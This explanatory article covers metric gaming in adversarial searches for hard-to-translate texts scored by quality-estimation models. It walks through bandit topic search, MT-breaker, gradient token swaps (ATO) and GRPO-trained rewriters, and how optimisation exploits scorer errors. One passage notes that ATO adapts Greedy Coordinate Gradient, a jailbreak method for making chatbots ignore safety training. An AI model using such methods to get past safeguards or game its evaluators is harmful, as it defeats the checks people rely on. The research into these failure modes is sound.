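# Metric Gaming in Adversarial Searches Scored by Translation Quality Estimation

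## What is quality estimation, and why search for texts that score badly?

Quality estimation (QE) is the automatic scoring of a machine translation using only the source text and the translation, without a correct translation for comparison. Developers use it to clean training data, choose among candidate translations, and look for weaknesses in translation systems. To find weaknesses, a program makes different versions of an existing text, has the system translate each one, and keeps the version whose translation gets the lowest score. Ideally, this is a text the system translates badly.

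A translation with a low score may not be bad, because the score comes from another model (the scorer), which also makes mistakes. A search for low scores therefore finds both bad translations and acceptable ones that the scorer marks as bad. Metric gaming occurs when scores fall because the scorer is wrong, not because the translations have got worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a program that keeps the lowest-scoring texts will keep those the scorer misjudged along with those that were translated badly.

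### Scoring with a reference and without one

The older way to judge a machine translation is to compare it with a reference, a correct translation of the same text written by a person. Metrics such as BLEU and chrF measure how many short sequences of words or characters the machine's output shares with the reference. These metrics are easy to compute, but they become less useful as systems improve, because most sentences have many acceptable translations. For example, "They postponed the meeting to Friday" scores poorly against the reference "The meeting was put off until Friday" because the two share only a few words, even though they mean the same thing.

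Newer reference-based metrics are neural networks that compare meaning more than wording, but they still depend on the reference, which may be mediocre. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publicly compares translation systems each year, and in 2025 professional agencies wrote its references. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that these human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them.

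QE scores a translation without a reference. According to Kocmi and colleagues, reference-based metrics usually agree better with human judges when the reference is good, but reference-free metrics are less affected when it is poor.

### What human raters do

Scorers learn what counts as a good translation from human ratings. The simplest kind of rating is Direct Assessment, a single number from 0 to 100 for each translation. Two more careful methods, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA), are also common in this field, and one short example can illustrate both.

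*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a translation from English into Malayalam. The English sentence says that once a new tax takes effect on July 1, train passengers will pay slightly more "to travel AC and first class". The Malayalam translation says that train fares will rise slightly from July 1 but leaves out the classes. All three annotators noticed that something was missing.

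In MQM, an expert marks each error with its type and severity. The error here is an omission, and the expert would probably call it major because a reader would now believe that every fare is going up. The usual weights are 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. If the translation had also misspelled the month, a minor error, the total would be 5 + 1 = 6. A lower total is better, but WMT puts a minus sign in front of it, so higher WMT scores are better. For Japanese to Chinese in 2025, the human translation averaged −3.5 per segment, and the lowest-ranked system that people evaluated averaged −18.3.

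In ESA, the annotator marks the same two errors as major and minor, without labelling their types, and then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe each band of scores in *Contrastive ESA*, a newer version in which annotators see several translations side by side. A translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading. One between 45 and 60 conveys the main ideas with noticeable inaccuracies or omissions, and one at 20 or below needs retranslating from scratch. The train sentence would plausibly fall in the 45–60 band, although another annotator might well give it 70. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiments, two professional translators who scored the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the set-up.

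### From ratings to a scorer

CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, introduced, is a good example of how a trained scorer works. It joins the translation and the source into one sequence and passes them through a multilingual language model, which turns the pair into a long list of numbers. A small network on top reduces that list to a single predicted score, $\hat{y}$. Each training example comes with a human score, $y$, and training adjusts the model to shrink the squared difference between the two:

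$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y-\hat{y})^2$$

The developers first trained on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs, which people had rated for WMT between 2017 and 2019. They included reference translations at this stage as extra training signal, then continued training with only sources and translations. Some versions also learned to label each translated word as OK or BAD.

The resulting model predicts ratings. Its sentence-level training doesn't define what an error is, so any feature of a text that tends to occur with low ratings can lower the prediction, whether or not the translation is wrong. Agreement with human rankings also varies widely by language pair. An ensemble of six models reached 0.871 for Romanian to English and 0.380 for English to Japanese, on a scale where 1 means that the scorer and humans rank the translations identically. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023)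 improved on the 2022 model's correlations by up to 0.10 in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*.

The other recurring scorers are xCOMET, Google's MetricX and GEMBA. xCOMET and MetricX are trained metrics that normally take a reference but can do quality estimation by running without one. xCOMET also marks where in the translation it detects errors. GEMBA prompts a general-purpose language model to rate the translation, so it needs no special training. Its GEMBA-ESA variant follows the ESA procedure.

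Sentinel is a difficulty estimator, which predicts from the source text alone how well that text will be translated. It was first trained to find out how much of a quality score can be predicted without seeing the translation. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, tested how well various tools rank source texts by the human scores that a given system's translations received. An improved Sentinel reached an average correlation of 0.182, while xCOMET, which had access to the translations, reached 0.221. That access therefore added rather little when the task was to compare different texts, as a search does. Evaluations of QE scorers more often compare several translations of one text.

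The scales run in different directions, which makes raw numbers easy to misread.

| Scorer | Input | Usual range | A low number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | source and translation | about 0 to 1 | bad translation |
| xCOMET | source and translation, reference optional | 0 to 1 | bad translation |
| MetricX | source and translation, reference optional | 0 to 25 | good translation (it predicts error) |
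| GEMBA-ESA | source and translation, in a prompt | 0 to 100 | bad translation |
| Sentinel | source only | no fixed range | difficult text |

Even on the same scale, a score can mean different things depending on the model. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) note in their Last Translation Benchmark paper that the 2022 COMET model for quality estimation scores most translations between 0.6 and 0.8. When the WMT25 organisers ran a larger CometKiwi model on their own data, professional reference translations averaged 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source averaged 0.23. Someone used to the older model would read 0.55 as a bad score.

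### Why researchers want harder texts

When every system translates a test set well, we learn little about any of them from the results. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had several systems translate 100 English texts from the WMT24 test set into five languages, and scored the translations with QE rescaled to run from 0 (poor) to 100 (perfect). Gemma 3 averaged 89.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 89.2. These averages are too close together to show which system is best, and they reveal little about what any of the three gets wrong.

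Human scores for the same test set also cluster near the top of the scale. Proietti and colleagues found that the best system in each language pair almost always received between 90 and 100 ESA points, and that the top systems made hardly any errors when translating from English into Spanish.

The WMT25 organisers responded by choosing harder material. They ran Sentinel over candidate news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts, kept the documents it rated most difficult, and removed garbled ones by hand. The official results showed more room for improvement than the talk of saturation suggests. The best machine system averaged above 90 in five of the 14 language pairs that annotators scored with ESA, and below 80 in another five. The best average was 94.2 for English to Serbian and 9.8 for English to Maasai, a language with little training data. These scores are not directly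 comparable with those from 2024, since the texts, systems and annotators all changed. For most segments, however, at least one system produced a translation scoring 90–100.

So the ceiling effect is real for well-resourced languages and ordinary text, but much less so elsewhere. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, whose first release includes examples accepted before September 2026, still describe standard benchmarks as approaching saturation.

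Selecting hard texts from an existing collection works only if the collection contains them, and Zouhar, Xu and colleagues argue that too few hard examples occur naturally. They also interviewed experts who test translation systems. These experts entered a text, read the translation, and changed the text until the system made a mistake, rather than searching through archives. An automatic search imitates this process.

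### Why the searches do without references

A newly written text has no reference translation. The search can't reuse the reference for the original text (the seed text), because after a few changes the rewritten text no longer matches it. With 100 seed texts, ten rewrites of each and five target languages, a search on a single translation system produces 5,000 new text-and-language combinations, and a professional would have to translate each one before a reference-based metric could score it. A QE scorer needs only the text and the machine's output.

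References are becoming less common on standard tests too. For its 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) made them optional and warned that some language pairs would probably have none. The other pairs would have machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. The problem is worse for difficult texts, because they are hard for professional translators too.

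### Four possible cases

One threshold separates high scores from low ones, and another separates good translations from bad ones. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary because human raters can disagree widely. Together, they divide the results into four groups.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translation | genuine error, found | genuine error, missed |
| Good translation | false alarm | good translation, passed |

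WMT has examples for both cells where score and quality disagree. One English source text from 2026, evidently about a racehorse, described the animal as "travelling beautifully". Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues reproduce four Czech translations of it. Google Translate used the ordinary verb for going on a journey. Human raters gave its translation 70, the lowest score of the four, but an automatic metric gave it 86.0, the highest. The same metric gave 83.2 to the translation that human raters scored at 100.

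The 2025 Icelandic data contain a likely false alarm. Annotators gave the professional human translation 87.5, about ten points more than the best machine system. The organisers also had the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A rate the human translation with the GEMBA-ESA prompt, and Command A scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A may underrate the translation because its developers did not optimise the model for Icelandic.

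A search for translation failures goes wrong mainly through false alarms, which are good translations with low scores. The search keeps the lowest-scoring translations, so false alarms end up in its results and look like failures it has found. If a bad translation gets a high score, the search misses a failure, but its results are no less accurate.

Training a translation system to please a scorer reverses this. Training rewards high scores, so what it can exploit is bad translations that the scorer likes. The organisers expected something of the kind in 2025: *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic rankings might favour systems that use QE to choose among their own outputs. The developers of one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had used xCOMET and a GEMBA prompt as training signals. The automatic ranking put it first in all but one language pair.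 Human raters placed it somewhere between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese, and for English to Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues think that the training signals may explain the gap in rankings, and they add that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, a fault that QE scorers would probably overlook. (The system was no fraud. People still ranked it best among the smaller open models in ten language pairs.)

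A scorer that rarely gives bad translations high scores would hold up well against this kind of training, but it could still give many good translations low scores. Its record as a training signal is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when a search pushes scores down.

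## How do the searches find low-scoring texts?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 searched for English texts that machine translation handles badly, each using quality estimation scores differently. One uses the scores to choose which web topics to sample next. Another has a language model rewrite a text ten times, then selects the lowest-scoring result at the end. A third follows the scorer's gradients, and a fourth trains a rewriting model to lower the scores. A scorer's mistakes can mislead a search only where the search uses its scores, so these differences determine how much metric gaming is possible.

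### Sampling web topics

In *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) looked for hard texts that already exist online. A language model built a tree of about 3,200 topics, starting from science, business, law, education and culture and repeatedly splitting each topic into five narrower ones. The search chose among these topics and did not edit any text. To draw an example from a topic, a language model with access to Google Search extracted passages of 20 to 40 words from the results and recorded their sources.

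Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated the examples into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. The scorer was a GEMBA-style prompt running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one of the three systems was also grading its own work. The difficulty of a text $x$ is 100 minus its average score across the set of translation systems $M$, where $m(x)$ is the translation by system $m$:

$$d_x = 100 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathrm{QE}(x, m(x))$$

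A topic's difficulty is the average difficulty of its texts. One text is weak evidence about its topic, since hard topics contain some easy texts and vice versa. Scoring many texts from all 3,200 topics would measure each topic's difficulty reliably, but it would take a lot of computation. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to pay for every pull. Here each topic is a machine, and a pull means drawing one text, translating it and scoring it.

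The most successful strategy that Xu and colleagues tried is called ε-greedy. Before each pull, it follows one of two rules:

1. With probability ε, which they set to 0.7, it picks at random a topic that it has never sampled.
2. Otherwise it returns to the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, ignoring any topic from which it has already drawn $c$ texts.

Once every topic has at least one sample, only the second rule applies.

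Suppose the average difficulty is 22 for concrete masonry after three texts, 30 for tenancy law after one, and 6 for Baroque music after two. The next text has a 70% chance of coming from a new topic and a 30% chance of coming from tenancy law, which has the highest average. If a second tenancy text has a difficulty of 10, the average for tenancy law drops to 20, and masonry then has the highest average. The search will probably never sample Baroque music again.

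The cap $c$ keeps the search from using its whole budget on one promising topic. The table below gives the average difficulty of the ten topics each strategy had picked after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 samples. For comparison, the ten hardest topics in the full set averaged 24.56.

| Strategy | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random topics | 12.33 | 15.07 | 16.27 |
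| Greedy, without a cap | 12.33 | 15.07 | 22.65 |
| Greedy, on a random 10% of topics | 11.79 | 17.95 | 18.19 |
| ε-greedy | 13.26 | 19.66 | 23.66 |

The plain greedy strategy has to sample every topic once before it can return to any of them, so for the first 3,000 samples it does no better than chance. It then improves very quickly and is briefly ahead of ε-greedy at 4,000 samples (22.06 against 21.50), but it gets stuck soon afterwards. Searching only a random tenth of the topics helps early on, but progress then stalls because most of the hardest topics lie outside that tenth.

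The full set held 25 texts per topic, or about 80,000 in all. A search that stops after 5,000 does about 6% of the work, a roughly 17-fold reduction. Xu and colleagues also mention a 100-fold reduction, which doesn't follow from the 6%. With ε at 0.7, the search should have visited nearly every topic by about the 4,600th sample, so most of the reduction must come from not going back to topics that looked easy the first time.

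Such savings matter because scoring takes more computation than translating. A translation averaged 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the scorer's response averaged 595 because it is prompted to reason through the errors before giving a number. With three systems and four target languages, a single English text can require 12 translations and 12 scoring responses.

The benchmark of 24.56 also comes from GEMBA. Xu and colleagues treat the scorer's output as the truth about difficulty, and they acknowledge that some topics may stand out only because of noise in the scores. Returning to a topic for more texts helps random errors average out, but it doesn't help if the scorer consistently gives good translations on that topic low scores. Xu and colleagues also ran searches guided by MetricX, alone and averaged with GEMBA, and found that using a single metric as the guide encourages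 gaming.

The five hardest topics it found were all legal. The hardest, with a difficulty of 39.5, was the distinction between prison and jail, which are both ordinarily *Gefängnis* in German. On the same scale, the news texts from WMT24 averaged 6.4 and those from WMT25 averaged 14.3, although the WMT texts are longer and so have more room for errors.

### Rewriting a text round by round

MT-breaker, which Zouhar and colleagues introduced in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, starts from an existing text and changes it. In their main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting:

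1. The translation system under test translates the current text.
2. The rewriting model receives every version so far, along with its translation, and writes a new version that should be harder to translate.
3. After ten rounds, the scorer rates all 11 versions, including the seed text, and the search returns the one with the lowest score.

If $s_k$ is the text after round $k$ and $t_k$ its translation, the final choice is

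$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{0 \le k \le 10} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{MetricX}(s_k,t_k) + \mathrm{Gemini}(s_k,t_k)\big]$$

with both scores converted to a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (perfect). The second score comes from a prompted Gemini model.

In this basic version, the rewriting model receives only the translations, not their scores, and has to work out what went wrong in them. This separates the search from the scorer, though perhaps not entirely. The rewriting model and half of the score both come from the Gemini family, so they may well treat the same features as errors.

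One run into Czech started from a sentence about flying lessons: "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight." Its translation scored 65 from Gemini and 72 from MetricX, an average of 68.5. By the third round, the text had the student practising "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes", where "attitude" is the pilot's term for the angle of the aircraft. The scores fell to 40 and 63, an average of 51.5. No later version scored lower, so this one became the result.

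The last five rounds produced the same English sentence. Three of them also had the same Czech translation, which Gemini scored 70, 62 and 60, while MetricX scored it 73 every time.

The limit of ten rounds comes from interviews with seven translation experts. When an approach was producing no errors, some experts gave up after one or two attempts, while others went on for about ten. Several also typed ungrammatical sentences, repeated a word many times or entered random characters, which MT-breaker is not allowed to do. Zouhar and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep its edits grammatical, partly because scorers are trained mostly on grammatical text and might misjudge anything else.

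They also tested a version in which the rewriting model receives the score after each round. Its prompt asks for changes to at most 75% of the lowest-scoring text so far. One might expect this to work better, but it didn't:

| Version | Gemini score | MetricX score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed texts, unchanged | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| MT-breaker from a seed text | 67.5 | 76.8 |
| The same, with scores shown | 69.2 | 77.5 |
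| MT-breaker without a seed text | 45.4 | 57.9 |
| The same, with scores shown | 60.0 | 65.3 |

Without a seed text, the model invents its own starting point. In this setting, showing the scores made the final texts about 11 points easier on average, even though the typical round was no easier than without the scores. Zouhar and colleagues point to variance, which was higher without the scores (325) than with them (297). The minimum of several numbers tends to be lower when the numbers are more spread out.

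That difference seems too small to explain the gap. If the rounds' scores were independent and roughly normally distributed, it would change the expected minimum by little more than one point. It is more plausible, as they also suggest, that a model that knows which text scored lowest keeps revising it even when further changes don't help. The versions within one run would then resemble each other, so there would be less variety to select from at the end.

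MT-breaker can also target several translation systems at once. The rewriting model then receives all their translations, and the final choice depends on the average score across the systems.

### Swapping tokens along a gradient

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) describes Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), which changes a text one token at a time. The search uses no translation system. It is guided by Sentinel, a metric that needs only the source text and gives harder texts lower scores.

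Both searches described so far use only the number that the scorer produces. ATO also uses the scorer's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. To compute it, Kalikman and colleagues represent a text as a grid $T$ with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. If $D$ is the Sentinel score, the quantity

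$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial T_{i,v}}$$

estimates the effect on $D$ of putting token $v$ in position $i$. A single pass backwards through the network gives this estimate for every possible swap at once. Trying the swaps one by one would be hopeless, since a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 25,000 allow half a million of them. The estimates are rough, however, so the search uses them only to draw up a shortlist.

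The approach adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. ATO combines it with beam search, which keeps many versions of the text alive at the same time, because a swap that looks unhelpful now may lead to a better text later. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for each of the 50 texts in the beam and shortlist the 200 swaps with the largest gradients.
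2. Make 64 copies of each text, each with one swap from the shortlist. This gives about 3,200 candidates.
3. Score all the candidates on the full objective and keep the best 50.
4. Add 15 others at random, so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies of one text.

Punctuation stays as it is, and a position that changed in either of the last two iterations can't change again yet.

Following Sentinel alone would soon produce gibberish, so the objective has two more terms. The search minimises

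$$\mathcal{L}(t) = D(t) + 20\,\big(-\log P(\text{acceptable}\mid t)\big) + 50\,\big(1-\cos(h,\bar h)\big)$$

The middle term comes from a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is acceptable English. The last term penalises candidates whose numerical representation, $h$, is too far from $\bar h$, the average representation of the texts in the beam.

The fluency term has a weight of 20, so it should outweigh the Sentinel score. A fall in the classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.97 adds a penalty of about 0.4, while the average Sentinel score of the original texts was only 0.29 higher than that of the most difficult final ones. The search still produced strings such as "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The classifier most likely rated some nonsense as acceptable, which would mean the search was exploiting its fluency check as well.

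The objective also does nothing to preserve the original meaning. Its last term keeps each candidate close to the rest of the beam, not to the seed text, so the whole beam can drift away from the seed.

Kalikman and colleagues built two variants, which differ mainly in how they keep the text readable.

*ATO-Direct* replaces whole words with other whole words, typically one to three per text. Its vocabulary is the 9,865 English words that Sentinel's tokenizer encodes as a single token, and it leaves longer or rarer words in the text unchanged. One result thanks a customer and adds that "it was my cable to assist you today", where the seed text presumably had "pleasure". The program then picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity from all iterations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model (here Qwen 2.5 72B) predicts the wording, so the final choice favours fluency over difficulty.

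*ATO-TwoPhase* lets the text become incoherent and then repairs it. In the first phase, the vocabulary grows to 25,329 tokens, including word fragments, and every position except punctuation can change. The text with the lowest Sentinel score then goes through a second phase of 40 more beam search iterations, which minimise only perplexity. The program again picks the text with the lowest perplexity.

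The first phase of the search started from a news item saying that the Iraq Study Group had presented its report that day, and ended with the string about the shopping duo. The second phase ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today," which keeps only "at" and "today" from the seed text. Sentinel's difficulty estimate rose from 53% to 71%, although the new sentence does not look hard to translate.

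The average Sentinel score fell from 0.29 for the original texts to 0.02 with ATO-Direct and 0.00 with ATO-TwoPhase. Repairing the text in the second phase therefore left it difficult by Sentinel's standard, even though that phase did nothing to preserve the difficulty. The repair took 191 of the roughly 204 GPU-hours that the two datasets required. Kalikman and colleagues released 200 texts from each variant with their conference paper in June 2026, and an extended version of the work has 350.

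### Training a model to rewrite

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write difficult versions of whatever text it receives, whereas the other searches start afresh with each new text or topic list. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model produces several answers, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable.

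The prompt asks for a fluent rewrite that is harder to translate but keeps the meaning as far as possible. It suggests using idioms, wordplay, ambiguity and nested clauses. The training texts are the English sources from WMT25. Two fairly small translation systems, NLLB and Helsinki, translate the rewrites into Italian, and the 2022 CometKiwi model scores the results.

The reward for turning an original text $x$ into a rewrite $y$ has five parts:

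$$r(x,y) = 1.0\,r_{\text{td}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{len}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{sem}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cola}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{lt}}$$

| Part | How it works | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{td}}$, translation difficulty | rises as the rewrite's QE score falls below the original's | −2 to +2 |
| $r_{\text{len}}$, length | −2 if the rewrite is under half or over twice the original length; otherwise highest when the lengths match | −0.8 if far too short or too long |
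| $r_{\text{sem}}$, similar meaning | +0.5 if an embedding model puts the similarity at 0.70 or more, otherwise −0.5 | +0.4 or −0.4 |
| $r_{\text{cola}}$, acceptable English | a classifier's probability, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| $r_{\text{lt}}$, grammar | $1 - 2\log(1+e)$ for $e$ errors found by a grammar checker, but never below −2 | −0.4 to +0.2 |

The difficulty part is

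$$r_{\text{td}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(5\,(\mathrm{QE}(x) - \mathrm{QE}(y)),\,-2,\,2\big)$$

where "clip" means that any result beyond −2 or 2 counts as −2 or 2. The factor of 5 is there because differences in QE are usually small. A fall of 0.4 already earns the maximum, so the model gains nothing more by pushing the score further down.

Zogaj and colleagues give an example about a celebrity named Meghan, who has rebranded herself in "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people". CometKiwi scored NLLB's translation 0.69 and Helsinki's 0.49, an average of 0.59. The trained model's version calls the rebranding "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". Its translations scored 0.53 and 0.46, which average 0.495. The difficulty reward is therefore

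$$5 \times (0.59 - 0.495) = 0.475$$

or about +0.48. Nearly all of this comes from NLLB. With Helsinki alone, the reward would have been 0.15.

Before training, the same model was asked to make the text harder, but it produced a longer, more polished sentence about a "high-end lifestyle influencer" that was easier according to CometKiwi. Both translations of this sentence scored 0.85, which contributes $5 \times (0.59 - 0.85) = -1.3$ to the reward. The rewrite also has 37 words, compared with 15 in the original, so the length part subtracts another 0.8. This brings the reward to −2.1 before the other three parts are included.

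The trained model's version also changes the meaning, since selling poshness to ordinary people is close to the opposite of slumming it with them. If the embedding model had detected this change, the similarity part would have contributed −0.4 instead of +0.4. That 0.8 difference has the same effect on the reward as a fall of 0.16 in the QE score, so a rewrite that abandons the original meaning can still earn a higher reward than a faithful one. Zogaj and colleagues don't treat faithfulness as a goal in itself, and they included the similarity part mainly to discourage degenerate solutions. An earlier design gave a higher reward the closer the meaning stayed to the original, but the model responded by changing almost nothing.

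GRPO then compares the rewrites of each text with one another. If the $G$ rewrites in a group have rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of rewrite $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes rewrites with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It also limits how much the model can change in one update and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

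Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so two rewrites with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages as far apart as two with rewards of −1.3 and 0.48. When the rewrites are about equally good, small scoring errors can therefore determine which of them the model learns from.

Zogaj and colleagues trained four models this way. One took its difficulty reward from Sentinel, one from CometKiwi's scores for NLLB, one from its scores for Helsinki, and one from the average of the NLLB and Helsinki scores. They selected the averaged model as it was after 2,000 training steps, because later versions had begun to repeat a few stock phrases, although their rewrites scored lower. Once trained, the model writes one rewrite per text without using a translation system or a scorer. It applies to every new text whatever it has learned about lowering CometKiwi's scores, including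 any tricks that work only on CometKiwi.

### How directly the scores steer each search

In MT-breaker's basic version, a scoring error matters only if one of the 11 versions triggers it. In the topic search, an undeserved low score also brings the search back to the same topic, where the scores of further texts may correct the error or repeat it. ATO's gradients point towards anything that lowers Sentinel's score, including odd token combinations that no person would think to try. With GRPO, a trick that works on one text becomes more likely in the rewrites of all the others.

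The table ranks the four by how directly the scores steer the search, which is only one influence on how much gaming occurs. The studies also used different scorers, constraints and numbers of candidates.

| Search | Role of the scores | Guiding metric | What can change | Translation during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-breaker (Zouhar and colleagues) | choice among 11 finished candidates | average of MetricX and a prompted Gemini model | the whole text, if it stays grammatical | every round |
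| Topic search (Xu and colleagues) | allocation of samples to topics | GEMBA-style prompt on Gemini 2.5 Pro | the topic, never the text | every sample |
| ATO (Kalikman and colleagues) | gradients that propose token swaps, and scores that rank them | Sentinel | single tokens, with no tie to the original meaning | none |
| GRPO rewriter (Zogaj and colleagues) | reward that trains the rewriting model | CometKiwi, or Sentinel in one run | the whole text, with rewards for length, meaning and grammar | during training with CometKiwi, none afterwards |

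## Why does picking the lowest score exaggerate the failure?

Suppose a search draws ten texts at random, has a system translate them, and keeps the text whose translation gets the lowest score. No score affects which text is drawn next, so the search can't adapt to the scorer. Even so, the lowest score will usually make that translation seem worse than it is.

The lowest score usually reflects both bad translation and harsh scoring, so it makes the translation look worse than it is. Similarly, the pupil with the lowest mark in a class will probably do somewhat better on the next test, because bad luck contributed to the low mark. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

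### The lowest of ten scores

Let $T$ be the true quality of a translation and $S$ its score. Both are in standard deviations from their own average, so 0 is average and −1 is one standard deviation below it. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$T = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is the part of the quality that the score misses. $Z$ averages zero and is independent of $S$, so choosing a text by its score has no effect on $Z$. That leaves

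$$E[T \mid S = s] = r\,s$$

The lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With $r = 0.4$, the expected true quality is 0.4 × 1.54 = 0.62 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose scores and true quality both average 85 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the search would keep a translation that scores about 70 but has a true quality of about 79. About one time in four, the translation it keeps would be better than average.

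A longer search finds worse translations, but their scores overstate how bad they are by a wider margin. The lowest of 1,000 draws averages −3.24, which corresponds to a true quality of −1.30. The gap between score and true quality grows from 0.92 to 1.94.

Zouhar and colleagues ran something close to this blind search as a baseline for MT-breaker. They asked a language model to write a hard text from scratch, without seeing any translations. Single attempts averaged 81.9 on the Gemini score and 76.1 on MetricX. Keeping only the lowest-scoring of every ten attempts lowered the averages to 73.9 and 72.9, even though the model wrote the texts the same way. More varied attempts would probably have produced a larger drop, but the model kept reusing a few ideas, such as the quick brown fox.

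### Which correlation applies to a search

The latest WMT results use a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which leaves out the kind of error that matters most here, so they don't show that the correlation is much higher than 0.4. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces these results. For single segments in 2026, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 and the 2022 CometKiwi reached 0.426.

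PDP takes two translations of the same source text and subtracts one human score from the other. It does the same with the scorer's numbers, then correlates the human differences with the scorer's differences over all such pairs. Anything that shifts the scores of every translation of a text equally cancels out. If a scorer takes 20 points off all translations of legal texts, its PDP stays the same.

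Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed the measure and confirmed this property. For each source text, they added one random amount to the scores of all its translations. PDP did not change, while the ordinary correlation across all translations fell. PDP is therefore a fair way to judge a scorer that compares translation systems. But a search over source texts compares translations of different texts, so a scorer that is too harsh on certain texts will distort its results, and PDP won't detect that harshness. WMT's 2025 figures have the same limitation, and they are ranking accuracies, so they can't replace $r$.

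Dilanni and Deutsch also report the ordinary correlation across all translations, using MQM ratings for English to German from WMT24. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula to those values.

| Scorer, without a reference | PDP | Correlation across all texts | True quality, lowest of 10 | True quality, lowest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.397 | 0.428 | −0.66 | −1.39 |
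| MetricX-24 | 0.349 | 0.336 | −0.52 | −1.09 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.319 | 0.282 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Sentinel (source only) | 0.000 | 0.262 | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| CometKiwi | 0.288 | 0.229 | −0.35 | −0.74 |

Sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so its PDP is zero. But across texts it does slightly better than CometKiwi, which takes the translations as input.

These correlations are probably lowered by noise in the human scores. When ten annotators scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. If half the variance in the WMT ratings were noise of this kind, MetricX's correlation with true quality would be 0.48 instead of 0.34. The correlations are also inflated because they cover more than 20 translation systems, some much better than others, while a search usually tests one. Proietti and colleagues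 held the system fixed and found only 0.221 for xCOMET, though they used a ranking measure that isn't interchangeable with $r$.

A reasonable guess for 2024 scorers is 0.4, and newer ones may well do better. Even if Gemini 3.6 Flash kept its 0.736 across different texts, about a quarter of the apparent drop in quality would be exaggeration.

### Why a minimum rewards variance

For ten independent scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

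$$\mu - 1.54\,\sigma$$

A larger spread of scores lowers the minimum even if the average text is no harder, whether the spread comes from the translations or from the scorer.

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the scorer is perfect. The lowest of ten scores will be 15.4 points below average, and so will the quality of that translation. If the scorer instead makes random errors that also have a standard deviation of 10, the scores spread out more. The lowest is now 21.8 points below average, but the true quality of that translation is only 10.9 points below. The noisier scorer therefore makes the search look more successful even though the failures it finds are milder.

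The MT-breaker run about flying lessons contains noise of this kind. The three different Gemini scores for one unchanged translation have a standard deviation of about 5. If that is typical, scoring one translation ten times and keeping the lowest result would lower the Gemini score by about 8 points. It would lower the average of the Gemini and MetricX scores, which determines the final choice, by about 4.

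The translation system also added variation to the scores. Over the last five rounds the English stayed the same while the Czech varied, and the average scores were 71.5, 63.5, 67.5, 66.5 and 55. An unchanged sentence came within 3.5 points of the winning score of 51.5 because the system happened to translate it differently. Some of this variation may reflect a real weakness, since even occasional bad translations are a flaw, but one low score can't show how often they occur.

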